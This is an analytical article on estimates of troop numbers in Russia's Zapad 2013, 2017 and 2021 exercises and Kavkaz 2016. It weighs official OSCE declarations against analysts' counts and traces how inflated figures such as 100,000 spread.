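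A count of participants has to include the fleets' marines but not their ships' crews. The Baltic Fleet took part with ten ships. The Northern Fleet held its own exercise from 21 to 25 September with 30 ships and about 2,500 people, which OSW linked to Zapad because the two had a common theme. Elfving and Mattsson identified parts of a mechanised brigade and a marine regiment in the Northern Fleet's exercise, so some of the 2,500 were soldiers and marines, but nobody published how many.

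Air force personnel do not count towards the troop total either, although about 90 aircraft and helicopters took part. Järvenpää estimates that 6,000 to 9,000 naval, air and air-defence personnel took part in addition to the declared 22,300.

Staffs, logistics units and railway troops are a bigger problem. Järvenpää describes a group of 18,000 to 20,000 that "most likely" consisted of such units. The Vienna Document includes support troops, so this group alone could take the exercise past 13,000. But the number is poorly documented. In media reports, Elfving and Mattsson found 60 people in charge of rations and more than 100 doctors and medical staff. These reports would have missed many others, but they don't support a number near 18,000. Not everyone who helped would necessarily count, either. For example, a railway soldier who loads tanks onto a train at their home base supports the exercise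 without being in the field.

The army also held drills near St Petersburg and Pskov that overlapped with Zapad. About 700 soldiers trained at Kamenka, close to Finland, and more than 500 at Strugi Krasnye, near Pskov. Two sources from the brigade at Kamenka described its training as part of Zapad. These drills add little to the number of troops, but OSW lists 200 armoured vehicles at Kamenka alone. Unless most of those were tanks, which count separately, they would bring the declared total of 450 above 500, the threshold that requires observers regardless of troop numbers.

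### Interior troops and civil authorities

Russia's interior troops had military units and heavy weapons but answered to the interior ministry. The Vienna Document's rule on exercises does not mention them, so governments can argue either that it covers only the armed forces or that it also covers troops who train for war alongside the army, whichever ministry they answer to. The same question arose in 2017 over the National Guard, which had absorbed the interior troops in 2016. The National Interest's *Everything We Learned From Russia's Massive Zapad Military Exercise* reasoned that the official total almost certainly left out the guardsmen, if only because they were not formally soldiers.

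About 20,000 interior troops held an exercise from 17 September 2013 until at least 22 September, overlapping with Zapad's first three days. They practised freeing hostages, fighting saboteurs and guarding important sites. The evidence is mixed on whether this exercise was part of Zapad. President Vladimir Putin described it as an inspection that would run at the same time as the army's preparations. But the interior ministry's own notice, which Elfving and Mattsson cite, calls the drills "special exercises 'Zapad 2013'" in its title.

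Civil authorities are the easiest category to exclude because their employees are not troops. The transport and energy ministries took part in the inspections, and a regional government rehearsed a move to a reserve headquarters outside Nizhny Novgorod. Nobody seems to have published a total of the officials involved. Their participation is good evidence that Russia was rehearsing for a large war, as several analysts concluded, but it does not add to the number of troops.

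### Where the large estimates come from

The figure of 70,000 appeared in print just over a week after the exercise ended. In *What Do the Zapad 2013 Exercises Reveal?* (2013), Stephen Blank, an American specialist on the Russian military, attributed it to unofficial estimates by Westerners who spoke off the record, and gave no breakdown. He also argued that Russia could not have deployed only 10,000 troops, because every branch of the armed forces and several ministries had taken part. That is a fair objection to 10,000, but the official total was already more than twice as high. His argument does not establish the figure of 70,000 either, since a branch can take part with a single company.

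Järvenpää published a breakdown in August 2014. Its sources, military intelligence officials from various countries, are again anonymous, but readers can check the arithmetic. The declared 22,300, the 6,000 to 9,000 sailors and airmen, the 18,000 to 20,000 support troops and about 20,000 interior and civil defence troops add up to between 66,000 and 71,000. Järvenpää's total of "over 70,000" requires figures near the top of each range.

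Adding 25,000 people from a separate interior ministry mobilisation exercise brings the total to between 91,000 and 96,000. Järvenpää reports that some sources included them and arrived at over 90,000. This addition is the least certain part of the estimate, because Elfving and Mattsson describe one interior ministry exercise, with 20,000 troops and a call-up of reservists, so the 20,000 and the 25,000 may partly be the same people.

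*NATO Review* gives no source or method for its figure of 90,000. The figure is close enough to Järvenpää's widest total that both probably came from the same officials. Blank and Järvenpää may also have relied on the same people for their figure of 70,000, in which case the second publication does not confirm the first.

Karlis Neretnieks, a retired Swedish major general, gave a lower figure of about 45,000, including 20,000 interior troops, and added 2,500 for the Northern Fleet. He also mentioned unnamed sources that put the total near 70,000. He did not fully break down the 45,000, but published figures add up to nearly that many. The declared troops and the interior troops total 42,300, and the drills at Kamenka and Strugi Krasnye add 1,200.

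The collection that includes Elfving and Mattsson's list contains several incompatible totals. According to the foreword, there were more than 75,000 participants. According to the key findings, the real number was "at least three times" the official one, which they give as 12,500. Elfving and Mattsson arrive at about 22,000 for Belarus and Kaliningrad, and treat 70,000 as a claim from the Swedish press.

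| Who is included | Total | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Troops in Belarus only | 12,900 | official |
| Troops in Belarus and Kaliningrad | 22,300 | official |
| The same, with the drills at Kamenka and Strugi Krasnye and the Northern Fleet's exercise | about 26,000 | published size of each drill |
| The same, with interior troops | about 46,000 | published size of the interior ministry's exercise |
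| The same, with support troops and further sailors and airmen | about 70,000 | anonymous officials, in Blank and Järvenpää |
| The same, with a separate interior ministry mobilisation | over 90,000 | anonymous officials, in Järvenpää; no source in *NATO Review* |

Published figures therefore account for about half of the largest estimate. The rest is possible, since Russia had called out 160,000 troops without warning in its central and eastern districts that July. But outsiders cannot check it, and much of it consists of people whom the Vienna Document does not clearly count.

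### Did the exercise pass 13,000?

The narrowest defensible count includes only the land forces in Belarus and Kaliningrad. It leaves out the interior troops, the Northern Fleet and every parallel drill. According to Järvenpää, the figures Russia gave the OSCE covered only ground forces. If so, this count comes to 22,300, well above the threshold of 13,000.

Järvenpää may be wrong that the official total of 22,300 leaves out naval and air personnel. Other sources speak of "servicemen" or "personnel" and list the ships and aircraft beside the troops, so the total may include some crews. But the number of land troops would fall below 13,000 only if more than 9,300 of the 22,300 were sailors or airmen. Järvenpää's highest estimate for all the naval and air personnel beyond the declared total is 9,000. Even if all of them were in fact inside that total, 13,300 land troops would remain. The two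 halves of the exercise also ran on the same days and held their final events on 26 September, so their troops were in the field at the same time.

Zapad 2013 stays under the threshold only if its Belarus and Kaliningrad parts are counted as separate exercises, and there is little to support that. Both parts had the same name and dates, and Putin described them as one joint exercise with the armed forces of Belarus. In the official scenario, the Baltic Fleet cut off the retreat of the same "terrorists" whom the army was fighting in Belarus. Belarus also sent a battalion to Kaliningrad by sea. Two accounts describe a single operational command but disagree about where it was. Järvenpää places all the forces under the headquarters of the 6th Army near St Petersburg, while Elfving and Mattsson place operational control at a headquarters on a training ground in Belarus.

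Zapad 2013 therefore very probably passed the observation threshold on the official figures alone. Järvenpää thought that Russia broke no notification rule by giving the two figures separately, though some of the officials interviewed thought it went against the spirit of the rules. Järvenpää may be right about notification, since Russia did report both parts, but the duty to invite observers depends on the total.

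### Who was allowed to watch

Belarus invited the military attachés accredited in Minsk and observers from Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine. Russia briefed the NATO-Russia Council in July and the OSCE on 8 August, and invited attachés accredited in Moscow. OSW reported that inspectors from Denmark, Lithuania and Norway also saw selected operations in Kaliningrad.

RIA Novosti announced observers from more than 60 states, more than belong to the OSCE. Elfving and Mattsson write that attachés accepted about 60 of Russia's invitations. The news agency may have confused people with countries, or counted attachés from outside the OSCE.

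Guests invited this way do not have the rights of Vienna Document observers, and the host chooses the guests and the day. At the Gozhsky range in western Belarus, 26 observers and attachés from 20 countries watched the closing event, which lasted about 40 minutes, with Putin and the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko.

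## How analysts estimated the size of Zapad 2017

Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for Zapad 2017, held from 14 to 20 September. The best-known forecasts ranged from 65,000 to 240,000. Forecasters worked mainly from the declared equipment, an order for railway wagons and official statements about which units would come. The most detailed estimates made after the exercise were between 40,000 and 48,000, and the highest of these included drills as far away as the Pacific coast.

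### What Russia and Belarus declared

*The Zapad-2017 exercises*, an OSW commentary (Wilk 2017), gives the full declaration as 7,200 Belarusian and 5,500 Russian troops, 680 armoured vehicles (250 of them tanks), 200 guns, 70 aircraft and 10 ships. About 3,000 of the Russians were to train in Belarus. BelTA (2017) published the Belarusian general staff's figures for the part in Belarus, and subtracting these from the totals gives the figures for the part in Russia.

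| | Belarus | Russia | Total | Observation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 10,200 | 2,500 | 12,700 | 13,000 |
| Tanks | 140 | 110 | 250 | 300 |
| Other armoured vehicles | 230 | 200 | 430 | 500 |
| Guns | 150 | 50 | 200 | 250 |

All four totals were below their thresholds, the equipment by 14 to 20 per cent and the troops by only 300. The official troop figure for Belarus barely changed during the exercise. According to Giles, a Belarusian general said on the second-to-last day that there were 10,175 troops there, including about 3,100 Russians.

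### Matching the equipment to units

Armies equip units of the same type similarly, so analysts can use a list of weapons to infer which units are likely to take part in an exercise and how many soldiers they have. Igor Sutyagin, a specialist on the Russian military at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, used this method in RUSI's *Zapad-2017: Why Do the Numbers Matter?* (2017), published just before the exercise began.

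For Belarus, the method supported the official figure. Sutyagin matched the declared weapons to a Belarusian motorised brigade, a Russian tank brigade, an artillery battalion and some support troops. These units have about 10,000 soldiers, as well as 134 tanks, 241 other armoured vehicles and 140 guns, which is close to the declared totals. The Russian 6th Tank Brigade, which has 94 tanks, had already deployed. The later Belarusian briefing supported this part of the match by counting 98 Russian tanks.

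The declared troops and weapons did not match as well for the part of the exercise in Russia. Russia declared 2,500 troops there, but the weapons it declared corresponded to a tank regiment with 1,950 soldiers, a motorised regiment with 2,525 and a reconnaissance battalion with 236, or about 4,700 troops. Adding the 10,200 in Belarus brought the total to 14,900.

Even without the match, the declared figures for Russia look odd. They work out to about 20 soldiers for each heavy weapon in Belarus but only 7 in Russia. Once crews and infantry had filled their vehicles, few people in Russia would have been left for headquarters, supply and repair.

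But other combinations of units could have the same weapons. Battalions from several regiments can together have 110 tanks, and a regiment can bring most of its vehicles while leaving many of its people behind. The estimate of 4,700 is therefore uncertain, but it did not need to be exact, because with 10,200 troops in Belarus, only 2,800 on Russian soil would have brought the exercise to 13,000.

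### The railway wagons

In November 2016 the Russian defence ministry published its rail transport order for 2017, which included 4,162 wagons for Belarus. Charter 97's *RF Defense Ministry Announced Large-Scale Troop Shifting To Belarus* (2016) reported that the ministry had ordered only 125 in 2015 and 50 in 2016. Neither of those years had a Zapad exercise, but the increase alarmed many commentators.

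Figures for the number of train wagons used in earlier Zapad exercises conflict. Lithuania Tribune's *Rekindled train wagon debate calls into question planned size for Zapad 2017* (2017) cites the ministry's statement that it used almost 2,500 wagons in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2009. The same article gives other figures of 100 to 120 for 2013 and 350 to 400 for 2009. The 2017 order was less than twice the 2013 number by the ministry's figures, but about 35 to 40 times that number by the lower ones.

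Sutyagin tried to work out how many troops the order could move:

- After routine traffic, about 4,000 of the 4,162 wagons remained.
- About 250 had already carried support troops to Belarus earlier in the year.
- The 6th Tank Brigade needed 734.
- The Kantemirovskaya tank division, with about 9,600 soldiers, needed 2,180 for a one-way journey. Sutyagin wrote that there was evidence that the whole division was deploying.
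- That left about 850 wagons, enough for another 1,500 to 5,000 troops, depending on how much heavy equipment they had.

This calculation assumes that all 4,162 wagons were available for the journey into Belarus. But the ministry had said in February that about 2,000 would go in and about 2,000 would come out. If so, only 2,081 wagons were available in each direction for the whole year. The Kantemirovskaya division alone would have needed more than that, leaving none for the tank brigade.

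The order also covered much more than Zapad because, as Wilk pointed out, it ran from 1 January to 30 November. Pavel Kovalev, writing in *Military-Political Review*, tried to separate Zapad from the rest of the year's traffic. Russian Defense Policy's *"Training" for Zapad-2017* (2017) summarised his calculation. A typical military train has 57 wagons, so the order was enough for about 36 return journeys. Kovalev allowed eleven for exercises by airborne, electronic warfare, engineering and communications troops, one for Russia's two permanent facilities in Belarus, and two for traffic after Zapad. That left 22 trains with 1,254 wagons, almost the same as the 1,250 he gave for 2013.

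Those 1,254 wagons could still carry more people than the 3,000 Russians declared in Belarus. In Kovalev's example, a motorised battalion with 550 soldiers and 120 vehicles fills 78 wagons, or about seven people per wagon. At that rate, the wagons could take about 8,800 people. At the rate implied by Sutyagin's figures for the tank brigade, they could take about 5,000. Carrying ammunition, fuel and food as well would lower both numbers. The order therefore does not confirm the declared figure, but it is too small for an extra tank division.

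A wagon order shows only what planners expected to need. Russia seems to have used far fewer wagons than it ordered, according to *What actually happened during Zapad 2017* (2017) by Michael Kofman, an American analyst of the Russian armed forces. Kofman thought that the General Staff might have planned a larger exercise in 2016 and then reduced it. He found nothing to support a rival theory that Russia had tried to send more troops and Belarus had turned them away. The Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* (2017) offers another partial explanation, that the army was testing its reformed logistics system.

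### The 41,000 unannounced troops

Most of Sutyagin's forecast did not depend on wagons at all. It included about 41,000 troops on Russian soil whom Russia had not declared as participants. In a companion article, RUSI's *Zapad-2017: Moscow's Rules* (2017), he explained who they were:

- The commander of the airborne troops had said that his headquarters and three divisions would take part. Sutyagin added a reconnaissance brigade that would probably join them and counted 19,000 to 20,000 people.
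- The commander of the Baltic Fleet had said that all the fleet's land, air and naval forces would eventually take part. Its land forces had 11,700 troops.
- The Belarusian defence minister had said that the exercise would stretch to the Kola Peninsula, in Russia's far north-west. Sutyagin took this to include two army brigades there, with 9,800 troops.

These 41,000, the 14,900, the Kantemirovskaya division and the 1,500 to 5,000 others add up to between 67,000 and 70,500. Sutyagin's published forecast was 65,000 to 70,000.

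He had reason to expect undeclared troops. By his account, Russia had declared 12,500 participants for the Kavkaz exercise of 2016 and afterwards announced 222,000. But the three officials had named the forces that would be involved, not how many people each would send.

Wilk had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion two weeks before the exercise. He thought the two governments had deliberately kept the official total below 13,000, but that this total was much closer to the truth than the press figures. His main evidence was the limited capacity of the training grounds, six in Belarus and three in Russia. He expected most training to involve single battalions, and the airborne troops to send only battalion-sized groups.

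### What the count afterwards found

In October, Sutyagin published an order-of-battle count in RUSI's *RDS Special* (2017). Using official statements and other open sources, he listed the units at each training ground and estimated the strength of most of those in Russia. For the Russians in Belarus he accepted the official figure of 3,100. His total was about 48,000, of whom about 23,000 were in the areas officially reserved for Zapad.

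The units he had expected did mostly appear, but they sent far fewer people.

| Force | Forecast | Found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Kantemirovskaya tank division | 9,600 | one battalion group, two artillery battalions, a reconnaissance battalion and some other artillery |
| Airborne troops | 19,000–20,000 | about 2,900 |
| Land forces of the Baltic Fleet | 11,700 | about 1,600 |
| Two brigades on the Kola Peninsula | 9,800 | about 1,600 |
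| Tank and motorised regiments matched to the equipment in Russia | about 4,500 | about 1,100 |

The later list includes only about 6,000 of the 41,000 unannounced troops. Sutyagin had identified the right formations but counted all their troops, although most sent only a battalion. Business Insider's *Here's what we know about the reported 100,000 Russian troops* (2017) reported that Dmitry Gorenburg, an analyst at the American research organisation CNA, had warned before the exercise of this tendency to count whole formations.

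Soldiers' posts on social media also encouraged analysts to assume that a whole unit was present when only part of it might have been. DFRLab's *#ZapadWatch* (2017) used photographs on the Russian network VK and on Instagram to trace units arriving in Belarus. It concluded that one post confirmed the presence of the Kantemirovskaya division, but a post from one soldier could not show that the division's other 9,600 soldiers had also arrived.

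Russian publicity added to the confusion about the exercise's size. At the start of the exercise, Russia suggested that the entire 1st Guards Tank Army was moving towards Belarus, which the Belarusian defence ministry denied. Kofman suspected that press officers had sent out prepared announcements about units that planners had already dropped from the exercise. He thought observers often mistook the press service's poor work for malice.

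The lower total of 48,000 is also uncertain. Its largest item is "up to 10,000" artillery troops around Moscow, Tambov, Nizhny Novgorod and Voronezh, all outside the announced area. That number comes from Russian defence ministry statements, and Sutyagin does not name the units. *Zapad 2021 and Russia's Potential for Warfighting* (Norberg and Simpson, 2021), a study of later exercises, found the ministry's data often vague, sometimes inconsistent and nearly impossible to check systematically. It also noted that the ministry may have reason to exaggerate Russia's strength. Without the artillery, the total could be as low as 38,000.

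The listed strengths also add up to about 52,000 if the Belarusian part is 10,200, so Sutyagin must have counted some entries at less than their maximum. The list includes more than 4,700 sailors, whom the Vienna Document does not count. About 13,700 other personnel on the list were in Russia's southern, central and eastern military districts or in Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia.

The list is more informative for the three training grounds Russia had announced on its own soil: Luga and Strugi Krasnye, both near Estonia, and Pravdinsky in Kaliningrad. Sutyagin's strengths add up to about 4,500 troops at Luga, 1,650 at Strugi Krasnye and 1,000 at Pravdinsky, for a total of roughly 7,100, almost three times the declared 2,500. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service later wrote that Russia had brought extra troops from other regions to the ranges near Estonia in 2017, which fits the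 high numbers there.

Including the 10,200 in Belarus, the announced training grounds had about 17,300 troops. The 23,000 in Sutyagin's summary seems to include neighbouring ranges, air-defence units and Baltic Fleet crews. The 17,300 figure still relies on estimated strengths, and the Belarusian total may include airmen and border guards. But the peak would fall below 13,000 only if more than 4,300 people were excluded or had trained on different days. The 17,300 figure is better evidence of underreporting than any of the larger totals because it doesn't depend on adding distant drills to Zapad.

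### Which exercises belonged to Zapad

The other estimates published after the exercise differ mainly in how many simultaneous drills they include. Kofman first estimated the total in an article for the European Leadership Network (2017), at about 45,000 Russians and Belarusians, perhaps half of them in the Baltic and Arctic region. He later explained that he differed from Sutyagin chiefly because he doubted that 3,000 troops on the Pacific island of Sakhalin and some Russian forces stationed abroad were part of the same exercise. His figure is therefore largely an adjustment of Sutyagin's and does not independently confirm it.

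Lieutenant-General Ben Hodges, who commanded US Army forces in Europe, gave a similar number on 2 October. AFP's *40,000 troops in Russian war games* (2017) reported his "guess" that Zapad had involved more than 40,000 service members. He also accused Russia of splitting the exercise into smaller drills to avoid the rules on observers, and said that from a professional military standpoint they "were all connected". Hodges may have had intelligence that he could not publish, since BBC's *Zapad* reported that NATO countries were watching the exercise with satellites and radar aircraft. But he gave no list of units or drills, so outsiders cannot tell what the 40,000 includes.

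Nicholas Myers, an analyst of the Russian and Belarusian armed forces, tried to estimate the number of participants in *The Other Russian Military Exercises of Fall 2017*, published in The National Interest. The defence ministry had reported at least 261 exercises across Russia that September. All the officially reported exercises in Russia and Belarus add up to nearly 150,000 participants, with some people counted more than once. Myers counted only the exercises that coincided with Zapad and seemed to follow its scenario, and arrived at about 40,000.

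Analysts had to judge which drills to count as part of Zapad. Myers included the Northern Fleet's training in the Barents Sea partly because it used missiles to keep an enemy away from the coast. He found only five such drills in September and October. Two were in the official part of Zapad, one was the Northern Fleet's, and the other two came a month later. The timing suggests coordination, but five drills is a small sample. Myers thought exercises in Siberia, Tajikistan and Sakhalin were probably separate from Zapad.

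He also concluded that Russia's figure of 12,700 troops was probably true for the exercises it had officially labelled Zapad-2017. Sutyagin's higher count at the same training grounds could also be right if Russia labelled some of the drills there differently. Myers found that some exercises in Kaliningrad had no official link to Zapad. In that case, the remaining disagreement is about whether Russia split one exercise into several, which troop numbers cannot settle.

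According to *NATO Review*, General Oleg Salyukov, head of Russia's ground forces, told the news agency TASS after Zapad 2017 that Russia had shown only part of an exercise that took place on many ranges. The Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic War Game Zapad 2017 Has Begun* (2017) reported that another general, Andrey Kartapolov, had explained the high estimates differently before the exercise, saying that preparations had occupied many people all over Russia for months and so inflated the apparent number. People who helped in June and went home would not add to the peak in September.

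In *The Anatomy of Zapad-2017*, Petraitis (2018) says he believes that Russia tests its war plan over four to six months and hides the test among other training. But he did not count the forces active in other military districts, because he lacked enough evidence that they were part of the same operation. If he was right to exclude them, about 13,700 of the troops in Sutyagin's list do not belong in the total.

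The estimate in *NATO Review*, 60,000 to 70,000, is the outlier. The magazine published it in December, two months after Sutyagin had reduced his own figure, and attributed it to unnamed "foreign analysts". The total resembles Sutyagin's forecast. Newsweek's *Russia's Zapad 17 War Game* (2017) reported about 70,000 as RUSI's independent estimate the day after Zapad ended, before any count had replaced the forecast. But *NATO Review* placed only about 12,000 troops in Belarus, while the forecast implied more than 20,000, so its estimate may have come from another source.

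| Estimate | Troops | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Official | 12,700 | exercises officially labelled Zapad |
| RUSI, announced ranges only | about 17,300 | listed strengths at the announced ranges, with the official figure for Belarus |
| RUSI, reserved areas | about 23,000 | apparently also nearby ranges and ships |
| The National Interest | about 40,000 | exercises that fitted Zapad's scenario |
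| Hodges, in AFP | over 40,000 | "connected" exercises, not listed |
| Kofman | about 45,000 | most of Russia, without Sakhalin and some forces abroad |
| RUSI, all areas | about 48,000 | drills from Kaliningrad to Sakhalin |
| *NATO Review* | 60,000–70,000 | Belarus and Russia, no breakdown by unit |
| The National Interest, everything | nearly 150,000 | all officially reported exercises that month, with repetition |

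### Where the figure of 100,000 came from

Before the exercise, the Polish general staff expected around 100,000 Russian troops, Lithuania 140,000 and Ukraine 240,000, according to RUSI. The 100,000 figure lasted, and both German defence minister Ursula von der Leyen and NATO secretary general Jens Stoltenberg used it. Giles found no visible evidence for it.

Gorenburg and Sim Tack, an analyst at the consultancy Stratfor, both pointed Business Insider to InformNapalm, a Ukrainian blog run by amateur journalists. According to Tack, Estonia's defence minister, Margus Tsahkna, was the first to spread the blog's estimate. Tack believed the blog had assumed 72 soldiers in every railway wagon and multiplied the total by 1.5 in case Russia was hiding some wagons.

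Tack did not know the exact calculation, and those two steps do not produce 100,000. For 2,081 wagons in one direction, they give about 150,000 soldiers before the multiplication and 225,000 after it. Both are closer to the Lithuanian and Ukrainian figures, though that may be a coincidence. To get 100,000, the blog would have had to assume that fewer than half of the wagons carried people.

Both assumptions were circulating before the summer of 2017. Lithuania Tribune wrote that Russian regulations allow 72 or more soldiers in a standard wagon. That figure applies to wagons filled with people, but most of a military train carries vehicles. The factor of 1.5 appears in Belarus Digest's *Will Russia occupy Belarus in 2017?* (2016). In it, Arseni Sivitski, director of a Minsk think tank, argued that Russia did not have to publish all its military transport, so the real number of wagons must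 be at least 1.5 times higher. He gave no evidence for the figure of 1.5. He concluded that Russia was sending a force almost as large as the 1st Guards Tank Army.

The wagon figure spread quickly, but DW and Defence24 (2016) both printed it as 4,126 instead of 4,162, which suggests a shared source. Later writers used the same wagon order to reach different troop estimates. Lithuania Tribune estimated that half of the wagons could move 30,000 soldiers or more into Belarus, while *ZAPAD 2017 Quick Guide* suggested perhaps 80,000 for the whole exercise.

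The Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the forecasts of 100,000 troops rested partly on the order for railway wagons and partly on estimates close to 100,000 for the exercises of 2009 and 2013. No count of Zapad 2009 supports such an estimate, and the highest figures for 2013 depended on anonymous officials and on including interior troops. In an interview with the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs (*Zapad 2017*), Kofman also blamed extrapolation from 2013. He thought journalists had started from 70,000 to 75,000 troops, added interior troops to reach about 90,000, and rounded up.

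According to Business Insider, the Washington Post reported an American military estimate of 70,000 to 100,000 troops in May, and the New York Times gave a range of 60,000 to 100,000 in July. By August, The Economist was citing NATO estimates of more than 100,000. The Jamestown Foundation thought von der Leyen had probably taken the top of a range from her briefings and ignored the lower estimates.

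These accounts may all be partly true. The blog could have supplied the number, the estimates for 2013 could have made it seem reasonable, and ministers could then have given it authority. Nobody published a calculation, so the number's exact origin is unknown. It may also have come from a secret assessment, but the forecast must have relied on plans and assumptions, because it was public months before the troops assembled.

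The figure of 100,000 troops remained in use after the exercise. Warsaw Institute (2017) reported that General Petr Pavel, chairman of NATO's Military Committee, said 70,000 to 100,000 troops could have taken part, and that Lithuania's defence ministry said up to 100,000. Giles found that The Economist had written of 100,000 troops going "to Belarus and the Baltic", but the higher estimates made after the exercise placed most of the troops elsewhere in Russia.

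### The costs of overestimating

Giles argued that the alarm before Zapad helped Russia, which benefits when Europeans fear its army, and that Moscow let Western media exaggerate the threat by saying little about the exercise. He also thought that the attention to troop numbers had distracted people from what the army was practising, such as electronic warfare and defence against air attack.

The railway figures also made it seem plausible that Russian troops would remain in Belarus after the exercise, and Ukraine claimed that most had stayed. Belarus announced that the last of them had left on 28 September, but a week later NATO was still not officially sure. Giles judged that unsupported Ukrainian claims, including the 240,000 figure, had damaged Ukraine's credibility and its relations with Belarus. Wilk saw such claims as an attempt to win Western, and particularly American, support.

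Kofman was more concerned that if governments repeatedly predict an attack that does not come, their allies may hesitate when the danger is real. He also thought the rhetoric had given Russia more credibility than Russia itself had sought. He did not object to the military precautions, such as keeping additional American troops in Europe during the exercise.

The Jamestown Foundation found that Russian media afterwards used von der Leyen's forecast of 100,000 as an example of Western exaggeration, although its analyst considered Russia's claim to have stayed below 13,000 "certainly false". The high forecast helped Moscow by making a real total of 40,000 seem small.

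*NATO Review* argued that states participating in the Vienna Document should not have to estimate the size of each other's exercises. It said Russia had withheld the information and then used the resulting mistakes to dismiss its critics. The German Marshall Fund's *Beyond Zapad 2017* (2017) likewise attributed Western concern about the exercise's size directly to Russian secrecy.

That is a good answer to the complaint that Western governments made estimates at all, but it does not explain why they kept repeating 100,000 without saying where it came from, or why the magazine itself printed 60,000 to 70,000 without naming its analysts. Giles proposed that senior NATO figures explain the basis for their predictions so that journalists can judge how certain they are.

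## Small numbers for the OSCE, large numbers for the public: Zapad 2021 and 2025

Russia has published exercise totals as large as the Western forecasts for Zapad 2017. It published its first six-figure total for an exercise inside the zone of application a year before those forecasts, for Kavkaz 2016 in southern Russia. For Zapad 2021 and Zapad 2025, the totals Russian officials announced publicly were more than ten times those they gave the OSCE.

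### Kavkaz 2016

Russia declared 12,500 troops for Kavkaz 2016, which ran from 5 to 10 September. On 9 September General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, told reporters that more than 120,000 people had taken part. According to TASS (2016), Gerasimov said they had taken part at different times and in three military districts, and that they included staff of federal ministries and the central bank. In the Southern district, no more than 12,500 troops had taken part at any one time, which Gerasimov said did not contradict the Vienna Document.

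This explanation correctly uses peak size, but for only one district. The Western district and part of the Central district are also inside the zone. If troops there belonged to the same exercise under the same command, Russia should have included those in the field on the same days in its count.

Five days later, Gerasimov explained the number differently at a defence ministry briefing. He said 12,500 was the number of servicemen who had taken part in live firing on designated ranges, as Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Military Resists Proposed Budget Cuts, Prepares for Major Ground War* (2016) reported. The Vienna Document has no such category and counts land troops whether or not they fire. It would also be a coincidence if the peak in one district and the number who fired both came to exactly 12,500.

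Sutyagin had put the announced total at 222,000, not 120,000. The higher figure probably comes from the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu. The Jamestown Foundation reported that Shoigu counted 125,000 service personnel and 93,000 civilian employees of the ministry. It gave the total as 223,000, although the two numbers add up to 218,000. Adding the roughly 4,000 reservists Russia also called up for the exercise brings that sum to 222,000, which may be how Sutyagin's figure arose.

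About 40 per cent of the 222,000 were therefore civilians, who do not count towards the thresholds, so it is fairer to compare 12,500 with 125,000. The larger number is still ten times the smaller, but it covers several districts and a longer period.

Writing for RUSI, Sutyagin argued that Russia habitually declares a small number and then readily admits to a larger one. The other named example is Kavkaz 2008, for which Russia announced 8,000 troops and official sources later gave 15,000. According to NATO's magazine, a Russian general, Yuri Netkachev, told a newspaper that the figures for that exercise were "officially underestimated" to avoid inviting observers. Gerasimov never made such an admission about 2016 and maintained that both numbers were correct.

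### What Russia and Belarus told the OSCE in 2021

On 20 August 2021, Major General Yevgeny Ilyin of the Russian defence ministry announced that about 200,000 personnel would take part in Zapad 2021, which was held from 10 to 16 September.

By then Belarus had notified the OSCE states of its part of the exercise. The chief of its general staff, Viktor Gulevich, said in BelTA's *About 12,800 people to participate in Zapad 2021 army exercise in Belarus* (2021) that about 12,800 people would train in Belarus, but that the Vienna Document applied to only 6,300 of them. Russia had given notice of 6,400 troops for its own territory. It explained this figure to the OSCE a month after the exercise, in the Delegation of the Russian Federation's *On the outcome of the "Zapad-2021" exercise in September 2021* (2021), and added that no more than 9,000 Russian and foreign troops had taken part in the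 Russian phase.

| | Belarus | Russia | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All troops | 12,800 | up to 9,000 | up to 21,800 |
| Troops covered by the Vienna Document, according to the two governments | 6,300 | up to 6,400 | up to 12,700 |

The delegation also told the OSCE that the exercise had followed a single scenario directed by the two countries' chiefs of general staff. After that, Russia could hardly argue that the halves were separate exercises, but it did not need to, because the two governments counted at most 12,700 troops. This was the same figure declared for Zapad 2017, and again 300 below the observation threshold.

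The total stayed low in 2021 because it excluded many of the troops taking part. In Belarus, it included all 2,500 Russians but only about 3,700 of the roughly 10,250 Belarusians. The other 6,500 may have been airmen, air-defence crews and others outside the land forces, though that would be a large share for a country with no navy, and Gulevich did not say who they were.

Another weakness of the 6,400 figure for Russia is that it covers only Russian forces. The delegation reported up to 2,000 foreign participants, and contingents from seven countries trained on Russian soil. Five of those countries, including Belarus, Armenia and Kazakhstan, belong to the OSCE, so their land troops also count toward the total. Just 300 such soldiers would have brought the exercise to 13,000, the number at which observers become mandatory. In War on the Rocks' *Zapad-2021* (2021), Kofman wrote that about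 400 Belarusians would train in Russia. If most of them were land troops, the governments' own figures add up to about 13,000, but the published numbers are too rounded to show whether the total reached it.

The equipment numbers were nearly as close to the observation thresholds, which are 300 tanks and 250 guns. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 versus Zapad 2021* (2022) lists 290 tanks and 240 "weapon systems", presumably artillery.

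NATO complained before the exercise that it had not been invited to send observers. Russia's defence ministry replied that fewer than 6,400 troops would be under a single operational command in Russia, according to The Moscow Times (2021). In October, Russia's delegation described the same 6,400 as the troops that the Vienna Document covers. Russia had again explained one number in two ways, first by who commanded the troops and then by what kind of troops they were.

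Russia did invite guests to the main event, on 13 September at the Mulino range in the Nizhny Novgorod region. The delegation counted 134 foreign representatives there. Russia did not invite the attachés of NATO countries, on the grounds that NATO had not invited Russian attachés to its exercise Defender Europe 2021.

According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service, Gerasimov said that 20,000 troops took part at Mulino that day. This figure damages Russia's position more than the 200,000 does, because it covers one range on one day, well inside the zone, so Russia cannot explain it by adding up different months or districts. It is also more than twice the 9,000 that the delegation gave as the maximum for the whole Russian phase. Either Gerasimov exaggerated or the delegation misinformed the OSCE, unless thousands of the people at Mulino were not in the armed forces.

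### Were there 200,000?

Some Western institutions accepted the public total. OSW's *The Zapad-2021 exercises. Russian strategy in practice* (2021) treated it as the true scale of Russia's recent strategic exercises, and described Zapad 2021 as the first Zapad for which Russia had announced more than 13,000 troops. This is true of the headline figures, but OSW itself had published numbers for the two halves of Zapad 2013 that totalled more than 22,000.

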